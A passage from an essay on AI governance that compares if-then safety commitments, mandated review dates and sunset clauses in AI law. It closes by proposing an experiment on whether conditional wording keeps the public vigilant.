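| What happens if everyone relaxes | The company may skip the test or weaken the rule | The law continues unchanged | The law lapses |
| Main weakness | Tests can miss the capability | Danger can grow between reviews | Protection depends on renewal |

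An if-then commitment suits a technology that advances unpredictably, because it takes effect when the danger appears. It also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a rule, since someone who doubts models will ever reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it. But it protects people only if someone checks whether the trigger has been met and the company keeps its word. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause. Conditions can also loosen a rule, as OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals could.

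A review date makes officials return to the subject even if nothing has alarmed them. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to advise each year, starting in January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Such a review protects only modestly against complacency, because officials can write a routine report and change nothing.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but they are risky when legislators have stopped worrying. In July 2023 an American programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks lapsed because Congress had not renewed it. The House had voted for an extension, but a single senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. A safer AI law would stay in force without renewal, require regular reviews and let a regulator tighten the rules as soon as a model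 crosses a stated threshold.

### Whether conditional wording prevents complacency

The evidence that conditional wording keeps people alert is indirect. The results on efficacy statements suggest that people respond better to a danger when they hear what would help, and a conditional verdict includes that information. Hagmann and colleagues' work on green nudges suggests that being candid about a weak measure can help protect support for a stronger one. Westwood and colleagues' voting game suggests that wording can influence effort as well as opinion.

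None of these researchers compared a conditional verdict on AI with an unconditional one. Readers might skip or forget the condition, or assume that somebody else will meet it. A long list of requirements could reassure them if it makes them think experts have a plan.

An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could show one group the confident verdict above, another the conditional one, and a third neither. They could then offer everyone a chance to write to a legislator about AI and count how many in each group did. A week later, they could ask those who had read a verdict what they remembered of it. If most remembered that AI was governable but few remembered the deadline, the conditions would have kept the author accurate without keeping the public vigilant.
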